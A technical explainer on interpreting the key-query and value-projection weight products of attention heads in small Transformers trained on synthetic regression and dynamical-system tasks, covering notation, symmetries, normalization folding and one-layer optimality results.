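# Reading the attention weight products W_K^T W_Q and P W_V as a circuit diagram in small Transformers

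## The two weight products and what it means to read them

A Transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates them layer by layer until they hold a prediction. Large language models are Transformers, but researchers also train much smaller ones on artificial problems, where they know the best possible answer and can compare it with what the network does.

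An attention head, the component that carries information from one token to another, has four weight matrices. Multiplying these in pairs gives two square matrices, the *key-query product* and the *value-projection product*. In some small trained models, both products are mostly near zero, with a few patches that look like multiples of the identity matrix. Researchers infer what the head computes from the positions of these patches. This practice, whose founding results date from 2021 to 2024, is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a network's procedure from its parameters.

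### One head, written out

Let $e_t$ be the token at position $t$, as a column vector. A layer never overwrites $e_t$. It computes a correction $\Delta e_t$ and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*, and they describe every head as reading from it and writing back to it. For the current token $e_t$, one head works as follows:

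1. It multiplies the current token by $W_Q$, which gives a *query*, $q_t = W_Q e_t$.
2. It multiplies every token $e_{t'}$ up to and including position $t$ by $W_K$ and by $W_V$, which gives a *key* $k_{t'}$ and a *value* $v_{t'}$ for each.
3. The dot product of a key with the query is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{t'}$ that sum to one.
4. The head adds up the values with these weights and multiplies the sum by the projection matrix $P$, which brings it back to the size of a token.

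In symbols:

$$\Delta e_t = P \sum_{t' \le t} \alpha_{t'} \, W_V e_{t'}, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(k_1^\top q_t, \dots, k_t^\top q_t\big)$$

After substituting the definitions, we get the score $e_{t'}^\top (W_K^\top W_Q)\, e_t$ and the correction $(P W_V) \sum_{t'} \alpha_{t'} e_{t'}$. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ appear only multiplied together, as do $P$ and $W_V$. The softmax doesn't change this, because its only input is the list of scores. So only the two products affect the output, and two heads with different matrices but equal products behave identically on every input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact when comparing trained weights with weights derived by hand, requiring only the products to match.

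Many of the cleanest readings come from models that leave the softmax out and use the scores as weights directly. This is *linear self-attention*. Each score is a single number, so it can move to the other side of $e_{t'}$, and the whole update fits on one line:

$$\Delta e_t = P W_V \Big( \sum_{t' \le t} e_{t'} e_{t'}^\top \Big) W_K^\top W_Q \, e_t$$

The bracket in the middle contains all of the context, and the weights appear only in the two products on either side of it. This separation makes it reasonable to study the products on their own, as fixed objects, before running the model on any input.

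The rows of the key-query product $W_K^T W_Q$ correspond to coordinates of the attended token, and its columns to coordinates of the current token. Entry $(i, j)$ scales the product of coordinate $i$ of the attended token and coordinate $j$ of the current token, and the result is added to the score. In the value-projection product $P W_V$, the columns correspond to the coordinates the head reads from the attended token, and the rows to the coordinates it writes to in the current token. Entry $(i, j)$ scales coordinate $j$ of the attended token and adds the result to coordinate $i$ of the current token. If a row of $P W_V$ is zero, the head never changes that coordinate of the current token, whatever the input. If a column is zero, the head never passes on that coordinate of the attended token, though the coordinate may still influence the scores.

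In larger models, a layer usually has several heads, each with its own pair of products, and their corrections add. Biases fit the same form if every token gets an extra coordinate that always equals one. Layer normalization, which rescales each token before the head processes it, fits less well. Elhage and colleagues fold its fixed part into the neighbouring weights, but this leaves a scale factor that varies from token to token.

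### Where the idea comes from, and how others write it

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied attention-only language models with at most two layers. They observed that *which* tokens a head moves information from is separable from *what* it moves and where the result goes. They called the first part the QK (query-key) circuit and the second the OV (output-value) circuit, and these are still the common names. They supported the separation with a thought experiment. If you run the model once, store every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. They also said that much of the mathematics was not new, and that computing attention through the products would be horribly inefficient, so the products are for analysis only.

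Patches of identity matrix are readable only if the meaning of the coordinates was fixed beforehand, as it is in the small models with hand-made tokens. The individual coordinates of a language model's residual stream have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to compensate, and get the same behaviour. A single entry of the key-query product then means very little. The 2021 work therefore also multiplied by the matrices that turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, so that rows and columns stood for vocabulary items. (Some writers reserve "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" for these longer products.) With about 50,000 vocabulary items, one such matrix has around 2.5 billion entries.

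The two-circuit view was still in use in 2025. An update from that year in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, describes an attempt to train wide replacement layers that mimic a model's attention layer, with a penalty that pushes each head towards low-rank QK and OV circuits.

Notation is a nuisance because papers differ on whether a token is a column or a row. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses rows, which reverses the order of every product. The 2021 paper uses columns but puts the query on the left of the score.

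| | Used here | Elhage and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | column | column | row |
| Output matrix | $P$ | $W_O$, equal to $P$ | $W_O$, equal to $P^\top$ |
| Key-query product | $W_K^\top W_Q$ | $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the transpose | $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, the transpose |
| Rows of that product | attended token | current token | current token |
| Value-projection product | $P W_V$ | $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, identical | $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, the transpose |
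| Rows of that product | coordinates written | coordinates written | coordinates read |

A mistake over the transpose is easy to make and hard to notice, since a transposed pattern looks just as tidy as the correct one. It swaps the roles of the two tokens, so that a head which compares the current token's present with the attended token's past appears to do the opposite. (The primer also divides each score by the square root of the head's dimension. That constant can go into the product.)

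### The two tasks behind most readings

Most of the readings concern *in-context learning*, in which a model's predictions improve with the examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The usual sign is that the model's error falls as the input gets longer. The tasks studied come mostly from two synthetic families.

One is linear regression. In von Oswald and colleagues' gradient-descent paper, each task has a new random matrix $W$, which they call the teacher. They draw input vectors $x_j$ with entries between −1 and 1 and compute labels $y_j = W x_j$ without noise. Each context token holds one pair, $(x_j, y_j)$. The last token, $(x_{\text{test}}, 0)$, holds a new input with its label left blank, and training minimizes the squared error of the model's prediction for that label. Most of their experiments use ten context pairs, with ten coordinates per input and one per label, so the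 pairs contain just enough information to determine $W$. In the main set-up, no teacher appears twice, so storing one in the model's weights would not improve its predictions.

The other is predicting linear dynamical systems, which von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, chose because it is closer to how language models train. A sequence of observations follows the rule $s_{t+1} = W^* s_t$ plus noise, where $W^*$ is a random orthogonal matrix (one that rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them), drawn anew for each sequence. The model has to predict the next observation at every position, not only at the end. Each step from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ can serve as a labelled pair, although the model isn't given any explicitly. The paper also covers systems with hidden state and nonlinear dynamics, but the readings of weight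 products come from the plain linear case.

In both families, the natural way to estimate the unknown matrix is least squares, which has well-understood algorithms. Someone interpreting the weights can therefore compare them with specific formulas, a large advantage that language modelling doesn't offer.

The format of the tokens matters as much as the task. The bracket $\sum e_{t'} e_{t'}^\top$ in the linear update contains products of two coordinates of the same token but no products across tokens, so a single linear head can relate an input to its target only if one token holds both. Regression tokens are designed to hold both. For the dynamical systems, the simplest case uses *constructed tokens* of the form $e_t = [0, s_t, s_{t-1}]$, which contain an empty slot for the prediction, the current observation and the previous observation. Each group of coordinates that holds one quantity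 is a *channel*.

### Blocks, and a misleading word

Channels divide each product into a grid of *blocks*, where a block links one channel to another. With three channels the grid is three by three. Suppose that the key-query product is zero except for an identity matrix in the third row and second column of the grid. The row belongs to the attended token and the third channel holds its previous observation. The column belongs to the current token, whose second channel is its current observation. The score is then

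$$e_{t'}^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, e_t = s_{t'-1}^\top s_t$$

Suppose further that the value-projection product has a single block $\eta I$, in the first row and second column. The head then copies the attended token's current observation, scaled by $\eta$, into the current token's empty slot. Together:

$$\text{first channel of } \Delta e_t = \eta \sum_{t' \le t} s_{t'} \, \big(s_{t'-1}^\top s_t\big)$$

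The prediction is a sum of all past observations, each weighted in proportion to how well its *predecessor* aligns with the current observation. One step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem, starting from a zero matrix, gives the same prediction.

That example is easy to interpret because its blocks are multiples of the identity. An arbitrary block $B$ would give the score $s_{t'-1}^\top B\, s_t$, with a hundred numbers to explain if observations are ten-dimensional. A block $cI$ has only one, the *block coefficient* $c$, which scales a dot product in the key-query product or a copy in the value-projection product. Blocks in a trained model match this form only approximately, so interpreters estimate $c$ as the mean of the block's diagonal.

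Researchers call this pattern "block-diagonal", which can be confusing because in ordinary linear algebra a block-diagonal matrix has nonzero blocks only along its main diagonal. In the dynamical-systems paper, von Oswald and colleagues use the term to mean that each block is close to a multiple of the identity, wherever it lies in the grid. Both products in the example above are block-diagonal in this sense but not in the textbook sense, because their main-diagonal blocks contain only zeros.

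### What a reading claims

Someone who reads a head this way might be making any of three claims, and can easily move from one to another without new evidence.

The most modest claim is the *structure claim* that the pattern is present in the matrices. Anyone who has the weights can check it. Von Oswald and colleagues make this claim for their deep linear models, where they saw the block pattern in every layer. It can still be wrong, for instance if the colour scale of a plot hides small entries.

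A *sufficiency claim* is the stronger claim that the pattern accounts for the model's behaviour, so that discarding everything else in the products would barely change it. Structure alone doesn't establish this. Many small entries can add up, and in a stack of linear attention layers, whose output is a high-degree polynomial in the input, an error in an early layer feeds into all the later ones. Testing the claim requires rebuilding the model from its block coefficients and measuring the loss. In the dynamical-systems work, the rebuilt model has 16 parameters per head in each layer instead of 3,200, and the trained six-layer model converges to the same test loss. This is strong evidence, but only for the kind of sequence in the test set.

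An *algorithm claim* holds that the computation is a known procedure, such as gradient descent. It requires a reference derived independently of the trained weights. For a single linear layer, that reference is one step of gradient descent, which the trained layer matches almost exactly, provided that the learning rate and the starting matrix are free to take their learned values. The 16-parameter description of the deeper models reproduces their loss, but von Oswald and colleagues call it "difficult to interpret" as an optimization procedure and could not connect it exactly to the multi-layer algorithm they had worked out on paper. They turned to less direct evidence for these models, training linear decoders to recover from the activations the quantities that such an algorithm would compute along the way.

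## Computing the products and removing what is arbitrary in them

Computing two readable matrices from a trained model takes a few lines of code per head. Choosing conventions requires the most care, because many different sets of weights describe the same model and some look much tidier than others.

1. **Extract the four matrices.** Implementations often keep all the heads of a layer in one array. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the original Transformer joins the outputs of all heads and multiplies them by a single output matrix, so $P$ exists as a separate object only after cutting that matrix into one slice per head.
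2. **Fold in the biases and the fixed part of layer normalization**, if the model has them.
3. **Multiply**, to get $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$. To catch a transposed product, take two random tokens, compute their score from the product, and compare it with the score inside the running model.
4. **Put the coordinates in channel order**, in the rows and the columns alike.
5. **Fix the scale**, if the attention is linear.
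6. **Plot every head and layer on one colour scale centred on zero.** If each panel has its own range, a head whose largest entry is 0.01 looks as strong as one whose largest entry is 1.

Computing the products and removing what is arbitrary in them is easy for the linear models in the dynamical-systems work by von Oswald and colleagues, because the tokens' 40 coordinates are already ordered into four channels of ten and the biases stay at zero throughout training. In most other models, removing what is arbitrary takes some work.

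### Biases and layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(e)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. For a token with $d$ coordinates:

$$\mathrm{LN}(e) = \frac{1}{\sigma(e)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,e + \beta, \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

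As Ferrando and colleagues explain, this is a linear map plus a constant if one treats $\sigma(e)$ as fixed, and the learned part can then move into the next linear layer. In the notation used here, the folded products are

$$C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_K^\top W_Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C \qquad\text{and}\qquad P W_V\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C$$

The gains multiply entry $(i,j)$ of the key-query product by $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so a block that is a multiple of the identity in the folded product can have unequal diagonal entries in the raw weights, and vice versa. The centring matrix $C$ has a smaller effect. With 40 coordinates, it turns a full identity matrix into one with 0.975 on the diagonal and −0.025 everywhere else. Models with RMSNorm, such as Llama 2, skip the centring.

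The standard deviations are not folded into the products. They still divide each score by $\sigma(e_{t'})\,\sigma(e_t)$ and each value by $\sigma(e_{t'})$, so it is worth checking how much they vary on real sequences before trusting a folded product.

Normalization can also act on the keys and queries after the projection, as in the models that von Oswald and colleagues train on nonlinear dynamics. The scale of a score then depends on the length or sum of a key, which one can't compute from $W_K^\top W_Q$, so the two products no longer determine the output.

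Biases are simpler. With key bias $b_K$ and query bias $b_Q$ (each including the contribution of $\beta$), and the extra coordinate of one at the end of every token, the key-query product grows by one row and one column:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_K^\top W_Q & W_K^\top b_Q \\ b_K^\top W_Q & b_K^\top b_Q \end{bmatrix}$$

### Changes that leave the model as it was

Some features of the computed products are arbitrary because certain changes to a layer's weights have no effect on its output. The table lists these changes.

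| Change | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Move an invertible matrix between $W_K$ and $W_Q$, or between $P$ and $W_V$ | no effect | no effect |
| Multiply one product by $s$ and divide the other by $s$ | no effect | changes the output |
| Reorder the heads | no effect | no effect |
| Blend the heads of a layer | no effect, if the blending is done consistently | changes the output, unless the heads attend identically |
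| Add a score term that is equal for all keys | changes the output | no effect |
| Rotate the whole residual stream | no effect, if everything that reads or writes it rotates too | the same |

The first row describes the freedom to replace $W_K$ by $A W_K$ and $W_Q$ by $(A^{-1})^\top W_Q$ for any invertible matrix $A$. Multiplying removes this freedom because $A$ cancels in $W_K^\top W_Q$. With a key size of 20 (the length of a key or query vector), $A$ has 400 entries that training can set to almost anything, so people use the products when they average or compare two models. The other rows describe freedoms that remain after multiplication. The algebra below is derived here from the definitions unless a source is named.

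### Scale and sign

In their regression work, von Oswald and colleagues note that a linear head gives the same result if one product grows by a factor $s$ and the other shrinks by it. They remove the ambiguity by taking the mean $m$ of the key-query diagonal, dividing that product by $m$ and multiplying the other by $m$. In their hand-built layer for one gradient step, $W_K^\top W_Q$ is an identity matrix on the ten input coordinates and zero on the label. If the step starts from a zero matrix, $P W_V$ has a single nonzero entry, whose size is the learning rate divided by the number of examples. After the correction, the trained products show this pattern so closely that one can check it by eye. (The panel titles in their figure misprint the key-query product as $W_K^\top W_V$.)

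The mean has to be taken over the diagonal of the block that contains the pattern. For a head on tokens $[0, s_t, s_{t-1}]$ whose only key-query block lies off the main diagonal, the mean of the full diagonal is zero, so we cannot divide by it. Another option is to rescale both products to the same Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which works for any pattern but leaves the sign undetermined.

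The factor $s$ can be negative, so a linear head with two negative blocks is the same as one with two positive blocks. The colour of a block therefore can't be interpreted without looking at the other product.

In a model with several layers, a channel that is empty in the input and ignored by the final readout can carry its contents at any scale, as long as later layers undo the change. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their one-number correction was enough for a single layer and for models that repeat the same layer. For deeper models with separate weights per layer, it worked only for some random seeds, which they attribute to scalings that affect each other across layers. In the dynamical-systems work, von Oswald and colleagues also clip the activations of their linear models to between −4 and 4 after each layer to keep training stable, so a rescaling that pushes values past these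 limits does change the output.

Softmax attention fixes the scale and sign of the two products. Doubling the scores, for example, makes the attention weights more concentrated. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models on linear regression and found that the heads divide into a positive and a negative group. The key-query diagonal and the entry of the value-projection product that carries the label are both positive in a positive head and both negative in a negative head. With linear attention, the two signs would cancel and both kinds of head would compute the same thing. With softmax, a positive head gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new input, while a negative head gives more weight to the examples that resemble it least and subtracts their labels.

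### Score terms that cancel in the softmax

Adding the same number to every score of one current token does not change its softmax attention weights, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each weight by the same factor. In the enlarged product above, the bottom row contributes $b_K^\top W_Q e_t + b_K^\top b_Q$, which depends on the current token but not on the attended one, so it cancels. A key bias therefore has no effect on a softmax head, and one can set that row to zero before plotting. The rest of the last column contributes $e_{t'}^\top W_K^\top b_Q$, which varies from key to key and can make a head attend more to certain tokens whatever the current token is.

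The same thing happens without biases if all the attended tokens have the same component along some direction $u$. Adding $u w^\top$ to the key-query product, for any vector $w$, then leaves the output of a softmax head unchanged. This may cause a strong stripe in the head's plot, so it helps to compute the average token first and check whether the stripe lies along a direction in which the tokens hardly vary.

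### Why linear heads are not separately identified

Blending heads is a larger problem than scale, and it is easy to miss because each head's plot looks complete on its own. Von Oswald and colleagues write the update of a multi-head linear layer as a sum over heads. The derivation from that formula onwards is original to this report.

Call the two products of head $h$ $B_h = P_h W_{V,h}$ and $A_h = W_{K,h}^\top W_{Q,h}$, and let $S_t = \sum_{t' \le t} e_{t'} e_{t'}^\top$ be the context. Coordinate $i$ of the layer's correction is

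$$(\Delta e_t)_i = \sum_{j,k,l} T_{ijkl}\,(S_t)_{jk}\,(e_t)_l, \qquad T_{ijkl} = \sum_h (B_h)_{ij}\,(A_h)_{kl}$$

Here $i$ is the coordinate the layer writes to, $j$ the coordinate it reads from the attended token as a value, $k$ the coordinate it reads from the attended token as a key, and $l$ the coordinate of the current token. The weights appear only in $T$, the sum over heads of the tensor product of the two matrices. Moreover, $(S_t)_{jk}$ is a sum of products $e_{t',j}\,e_{t',k}$ and doesn't change when $j$ and $k$ trade places. So the output depends only on the symmetrised version,

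$$\tfrac12\,\big(T_{ijkl} + T_{ikjl}\big)$$

If the tokens can take any values and there are at least two positions, the symmetrised $T$ is the most one can learn from the layer's behaviour, because the output is a polynomial in the tokens and the symmetrised $T$ fixes its coefficients.

To see what the sum over heads permits, take two clean heads and replace them with

$$B_1' = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(B_1 + B_2), \quad B_2' = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(B_1 - B_2), \quad A_1' = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(A_1 + A_2), \quad A_2' = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(A_1 - A_2)$$

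Multiplying out gives $B_1' \otimes A_1' + B_2' \otimes A_2' = B_1 \otimes A_1 + B_2 \otimes A_2$, so the layer computes the same function as before. But each new head has the blocks of both old heads in both of its products, so a reader would describe it as doing two things at once. In general, applying any invertible matrix $G$ with one row and column per head to the list of $B$ matrices, and the transposed inverse of $G$ to the list of $A$ matrices, gives such a blend. Rescaling one head and reordering heads are special cases. The key size limits which blends are possible, since a blended product may need a higher rank than the head can represent.

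Two training runs can therefore learn the same function even if the two heads have a clear structure in one run and a blurred one in the other. If the heads in a trained linear model have a clear structure, something besides the task loss must have selected that version.

The symmetry between $j$ and $k$ has a stranger effect. Suppose a token holds just two numbers, an input $x$ and a label $y$. One head keys on $x$, reads $y$ as its value, and adds the result to the current token's label slot. Another keys on $y$, reads $x$ as its value, and writes to the same slot. Both use the current token's $x$ as the query:

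$$\eta \sum_{t'} y_{t'}\,(x_{t'}\,x_t) \;=\; \eta \sum_{t'} x_{t'}\,(y_{t'}\,x_t)$$

The two heads produce the same output for every input. Yet a reader might describe the first as "find examples with similar inputs and collect their labels" and the second as "compare old labels with the new input and collect old inputs", which sounds like nonsense. Neither description of the layer is more accurate than the other, and the weights could also be split between the two.

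Exchanging keys and values takes many more heads when the channels are vectors. A single head can compute $\sum_{t'} y_{t'}\,(x_{t'}^\top x_t)$ with one identity block in each product. After the exchange, computing the same vector takes a separate head for each pair of label coordinate $y_i$ and input coordinate $x_j$, which keys on $y_i$, reads $x_j$ and writes to slot $i$. That takes 100 heads if both channels have ten dimensions, and ten if the label is a single number. The models in question have one to four heads, which rules out the complete exchange for wide channels, but the ambiguity is still serious for scalar channels.

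Blending is still possible in either case. When all blocks are multiples of the identity, one can compare two runs fairly by multiplying each value-projection block coefficient by each key-query block coefficient of the same head and summing over heads. This gives one number for each combination of four channels (written, read as value, read as key, and current), and the numbers are the same for every blend of the same heads.

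Softmax mostly prevents heads from being blended with one another, because it acts on each head's scores separately. The exception is a pair of heads with identical attention weights, for which only the sum of their P W_V products affects the output.

### Entries that the data leave undetermined

Some entries of a product multiply a coordinate that is always zero, or write to a coordinate that nothing reads. He and colleagues mark these entries for their one-layer regression models. The token with the new input has a zero where the label would be, so the last column of the key-query product never affects the prediction. The prediction is read only from the label slot, so only the last row of the value-projection product counts. With five inputs and one label, each product has 36 entries, but only 30 can matter in the key-query product and 6 in the value-projection product. The loss does not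 directly constrain the others, so a plot may show whatever values training left there. Greying them out keeps readers from looking for meaning in them.

Repeated channels have a similar effect. The six-layer linear model whose weights von Oswald and colleagues display uses tokens of the form $(0, s_t, s_t, s_{t-1})$, which contain the current observation twice. In the first layer, the two copies are identical, so reading one of them with coefficient 1 is the same as reading each with coefficient 0.5, and only the sum of the two coefficients matters. In later layers the copies may differ, because the first layer can write to one and not the other, and then the separate coefficients matter.

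### The choice of basis

Rotating the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix $R$ turns every product $M$ into $R M R^\top$. If the whole matrix is a multiple of the identity, it stays the same, since $R\,(cI)\,R^\top = cI$, but a layout of blocks generally changes. In two dimensions, for example, a 45-degree rotation turns a matrix with a single 1 in the lower left corner into one with four entries of $\pm\tfrac12$. When each channel has ten coordinates, a rotation can mix the whole layout in the same way, so the plot looks like noise even though the model computes the same function.

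Rotations within the channels are harmless if every channel rotates the same way, because each block $cI$ then stays $cI$. If the channels rotate differently, a block $cI$ between two channels becomes $c$ times a rotation matrix. The block is still a plain copy or comparison in rotated coordinates, but the mean of its diagonal may be close to zero.

The value-projection product maps one vector to another, so if the whole matrix equals $cI$, it stays $cI$ under any invertible change of coordinates. The key-query product compares two vectors, so if it equals $cI$, only rotations and reflections of the coordinates leave it unchanged, while stretching changes it.

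Constructed tokens avoid the problem of an arbitrary rotation. When the embedding is learned, one can examine quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the product's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions). If a product consists of identity blocks in ten-dimensional channels, its singular values come in groups of ten equal numbers, even after a rotation. Such groups therefore suggest a hidden block layout, but they don't show which channel is which.

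### The rank limit

The rank of $W_K^\top W_Q$ can't exceed the length of the key vector, because every score is the dot product of a key and a query of that length. Similarly, the rank of $P W_V$ can't exceed the length of the value vector. These limits restrict the patterns a head can show.

Put the block coefficients of a product into a small matrix $a$, with one row and one column per channel. If every block is exactly a multiple of the $n \times n$ identity, the rank of the full product is $n$ times the rank of $a$, so

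$$\mathrm{rank}(a) \le \frac{\text{key size}}{n}$$

Von Oswald and colleagues use a key size of 20 with ten-dimensional channels in their single-layer models and in the multi-layer models that they probe, so the matrix of block coefficients has rank at most 2. With four channels, its sixteen entries therefore can't vary independently, and a head can't consist of four equal blocks down the main diagonal. Some of the blocks in such a plot may appear only because of this rank limit. In the multi-layer models that they compare with a reconstruction, the key size is 40, the same as the token size, so the limit disappears.

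A head that would do best with a full identity but lacks the rank for it can produce something misleading. Take a projection onto 20 randomly chosen directions out of 40. The mean of its diagonal is exactly 0.5, and its off-diagonal entries have a typical size of about 0.08. On a heat map this looks like an identity matrix at half strength with some faint speckle, and the block-coefficient estimate agrees. In fact the head passes half of the directions at full strength and loses the other half completely. The singular values show the difference at once: twenty ones and twenty zeros, where a true half-strength identity has forty values of 0.5. (Weight decay can also lower the rank of a product, well below what the key size allows.)

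### What position adds

A head may also use token positions, and how much of this the bare product captures depends on where the model encodes them.

If the model adds a position vector $p_t$ to each token embedding $e_t$, the score becomes $(e_{t'} + p_{t'})^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e_t + p_t)$. The product $W_K^\top W_Q$ still fully determines how the vectors are compared, but the score is now a sum of four terms, which compare content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. Multiplying the product by the position vectors on both sides gives the last term for every pair of positions.

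If position has its own channel, it shows up as a block, though not necessarily a multiple of the identity. Von Oswald and colleagues give a construction in which each token copies the label from its neighbour, with positions represented by unit vectors. Its key-query block for position has ones next to the main diagonal instead of on it. The head uses only position, but the mean of that block's diagonal is zero, so someone who looks only at block coefficients would conclude that the head ignores position.

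Position vectors can also be added to the keys and queries after the projection. The appendix of the dynamical-systems paper describes this for the first layer of models trained on unconstructed tokens, though its methods section mentions adding an encoding to every input instead. Adding the vectors after the projection gives the score an extra term $p_{t'}^\top p_t$ that does not appear in $W_K^\top W_Q$. The models with constructed tokens have no positional encodings, so their products are not missing any positional terms.

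Rotary encodings, which many language models use, go furthest. They rotate each key and each query by angles proportional to its position, and the two rotations combine into one that depends on the distance between the tokens:

$$e_{t'}^\top\, W_K^\top R_{t-t'}\, W_Q\, e_t$$

A head of this kind has a different key-query matrix for every distance, and the bare product is the matrix for distance zero, where a token attends to itself. Two heads with the same bare product can behave differently at every other distance. There are also fewer matrices $A$ that can be moved between $W_K$ and $W_Q$, because $A^\top$ must commute with all the rotations. With a key size of 20 and a different rotation speed in each of the ten planes, $A$ has 20 free parameters instead of 400. For such a head, one should compute the products at several distances and plot them side by side.

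## Why the blocks become multiples of the identity, and when they do not

The blocks become multiples of the identity largely because of the data. Neither the random initial weights nor the architecture of an attention head favours such matrices over any others. In both synthetic task families, however, every direction within a channel is statistically like every other, so treating some directions differently doesn't improve predictions. This explains what a whole layer computes, but not why the pattern also appears in each separate head, which seems to depend on small initial weights and weight decay.

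### The symmetry argument

Take linear regression with a single number as the label, $y = w^\top x$. The input $x$ and the task vector $w$ have $d$ coordinates each, all independent standard normal numbers. If the blocks that the task doesn't need are zero, a linear attention layer predicts the label of a new input $x_q$ as

$$\hat y = \beta^\top U x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N y_n x_n, \qquad U = \sum_h v_h U_h$$

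Here $N$ is the number of context examples, $U_h$ is the block of head $h$'s key-query product that links inputs to inputs, and $v_h$ is the entry of the head's value-projection product that carries the label.

Now apply the same rotation or reflection $R$ to all the inputs and to the task vector. The labels stay the same, and the new problem is exactly as likely as the old one. The layer's prediction, however, becomes $\beta^\top R^\top U R\,x_q$, so $U$ and $R^\top U R$ must have the same average loss. The squared error is convex in $U$, which means that averaging $R^\top U R$ over all possible $R$ can't raise the loss. That average is

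$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(U)}{d}\,I$$

So for every $U$ there is a multiple of the identity with a loss at least as low. Since only one $U$ minimizes the loss here, that $U$ must be a multiple of the identity.

The factor $\mathrm{tr}(U)/d$ is the mean of the diagonal entries of $U$, which interpreters use to estimate a block's coefficient. In this setting, replacing a block with its coefficient times the identity cannot raise the expected loss. This is not guaranteed with several layers, because the loss is no longer convex in the weights.

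The argument needs only symmetry under sign flips and swaps of coordinates, which is much weaker than full rotational symmetry. Flipping the sign of coordinate $i$ flips the sign of every entry $U_{ij}$ with $j \neq i$, so a $U$ that is unchanged by all the flips must be diagonal. Swapping two coordinates swaps their diagonal entries, so these must be equal if $U$ is also unchanged by swaps. The weaker requirement helps in practice because full rotational symmetry is rare. The regression inputs that von Oswald and colleagues use fill a cube, and their dynamical-systems models clip each coordinate of the activations separately. Both break rotational symmetry but preserve symmetry under flips and swaps.

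For the dynamical systems, rotating every observation by $R$ turns the transition matrix $W^*$ into $R W^* R^\top$, which is just as likely if $W^*$ is a uniformly random orthogonal matrix. The best prediction for the rotated sequence is then the original best prediction rotated by $R$. Blocks that are multiples of the identity guarantee that the model's predictions rotate in this way, because they commute with every $R$.

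### What the one-layer theorems prove

Three papers from 2023 prove results of this kind for a single layer of linear self-attention trained on linear regression.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assume one head, standard normal inputs and task vectors, and noisy labels. They show that every global minimum of the loss gives the prediction $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i^\top x_q$, which is one step of gradient descent from zero. The best possible predictor for this task is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). In their proof, they first rewrite the loss as a constant plus the squared distance between the layer's effective weight vector and the ridge regression solution. The layer can't match that solution exactly, because ridge regression requires inverting a matrix and the layer's effective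 weights are at most quadratic in the context inputs.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, drop the noise and calculate an optimal block explicitly, but they don't show that all optima have this form. For standard normal inputs, the block is the identity times $N/(N+d+1)$. With $N = 10$ examples and $d = 10$ coordinates, the coefficient is 10/21, or about 0.48, and it approaches 1 as the context grows. The block's coefficient therefore depends on how much context the model had in training.

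Neither result shows that training finds the optimum. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does find it, although the loss is not convex in the two products. The proof requires a suitable random initialization and applies to training the merged products instead of the four underlying matrices.

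Mahankali and colleagues also replace the linear labels with nonlinear ones, generated for example by a neural network with random Gaussian weights. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression objective, provided the distribution keeps its rotational symmetry. This fits the symmetry explanation well, and it also means we can't infer from an identity block that the training task was linear.

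The theorems are weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues prove that a two-layer model with standard normal data, symmetric blocks and most other entries fixed at zero has some optimum with *diagonal* blocks, but they don't prove that the diagonal entries are equal. For more layers, they describe critical points, where the gradient is zero, though Mahankali and colleagues note that the proof only shows that the gradient can be made arbitrarily small. These theorems therefore don't establish the clean blocks that von Oswald and colleagues found throughout their six-layer models.

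### Unequal variances turn the identity into a preconditioner

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, with variances $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.25$, and the context has ten examples. The task vector is still standard normal. The formula of Ahn and colleagues gives a diagonal block with entries

$$a_i = \frac{1}{c_i}, \qquad c_i = \frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac1N\sum_k \lambda_k$$

which comes to $a_1 = 1/1.225 \approx 0.82$ and $a_2 = 1/0.4 = 2.5$. With a very long context, the entries would be $1/\lambda_i$, or 1 and 4.

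Zhang, Frei and Bartlett explain why a plain gradient step fails on such data. As the number of examples grows, $\beta$ tends to the task vector with each coordinate multiplied by its variance, so the second coordinate comes out four times too small, and more data does not correct this. The block compensates by preconditioning the step, making it larger in the direction in which the inputs vary less.

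The mean of this block's diagonal is 1.66. We can calculate how much summarizing the block by this mean would increase the error, because a diagonal block with entries $a_i$ has expected squared error $\sum_i (\lambda_i - 2\lambda_i^2 a_i + \lambda_i^2 c_i a_i^2)$.

| Block used for the prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Optimal, with entries 0.82 and 2.5 | 0.28 |
| Best multiple of the identity, $0.85\,I$ | 0.35 |
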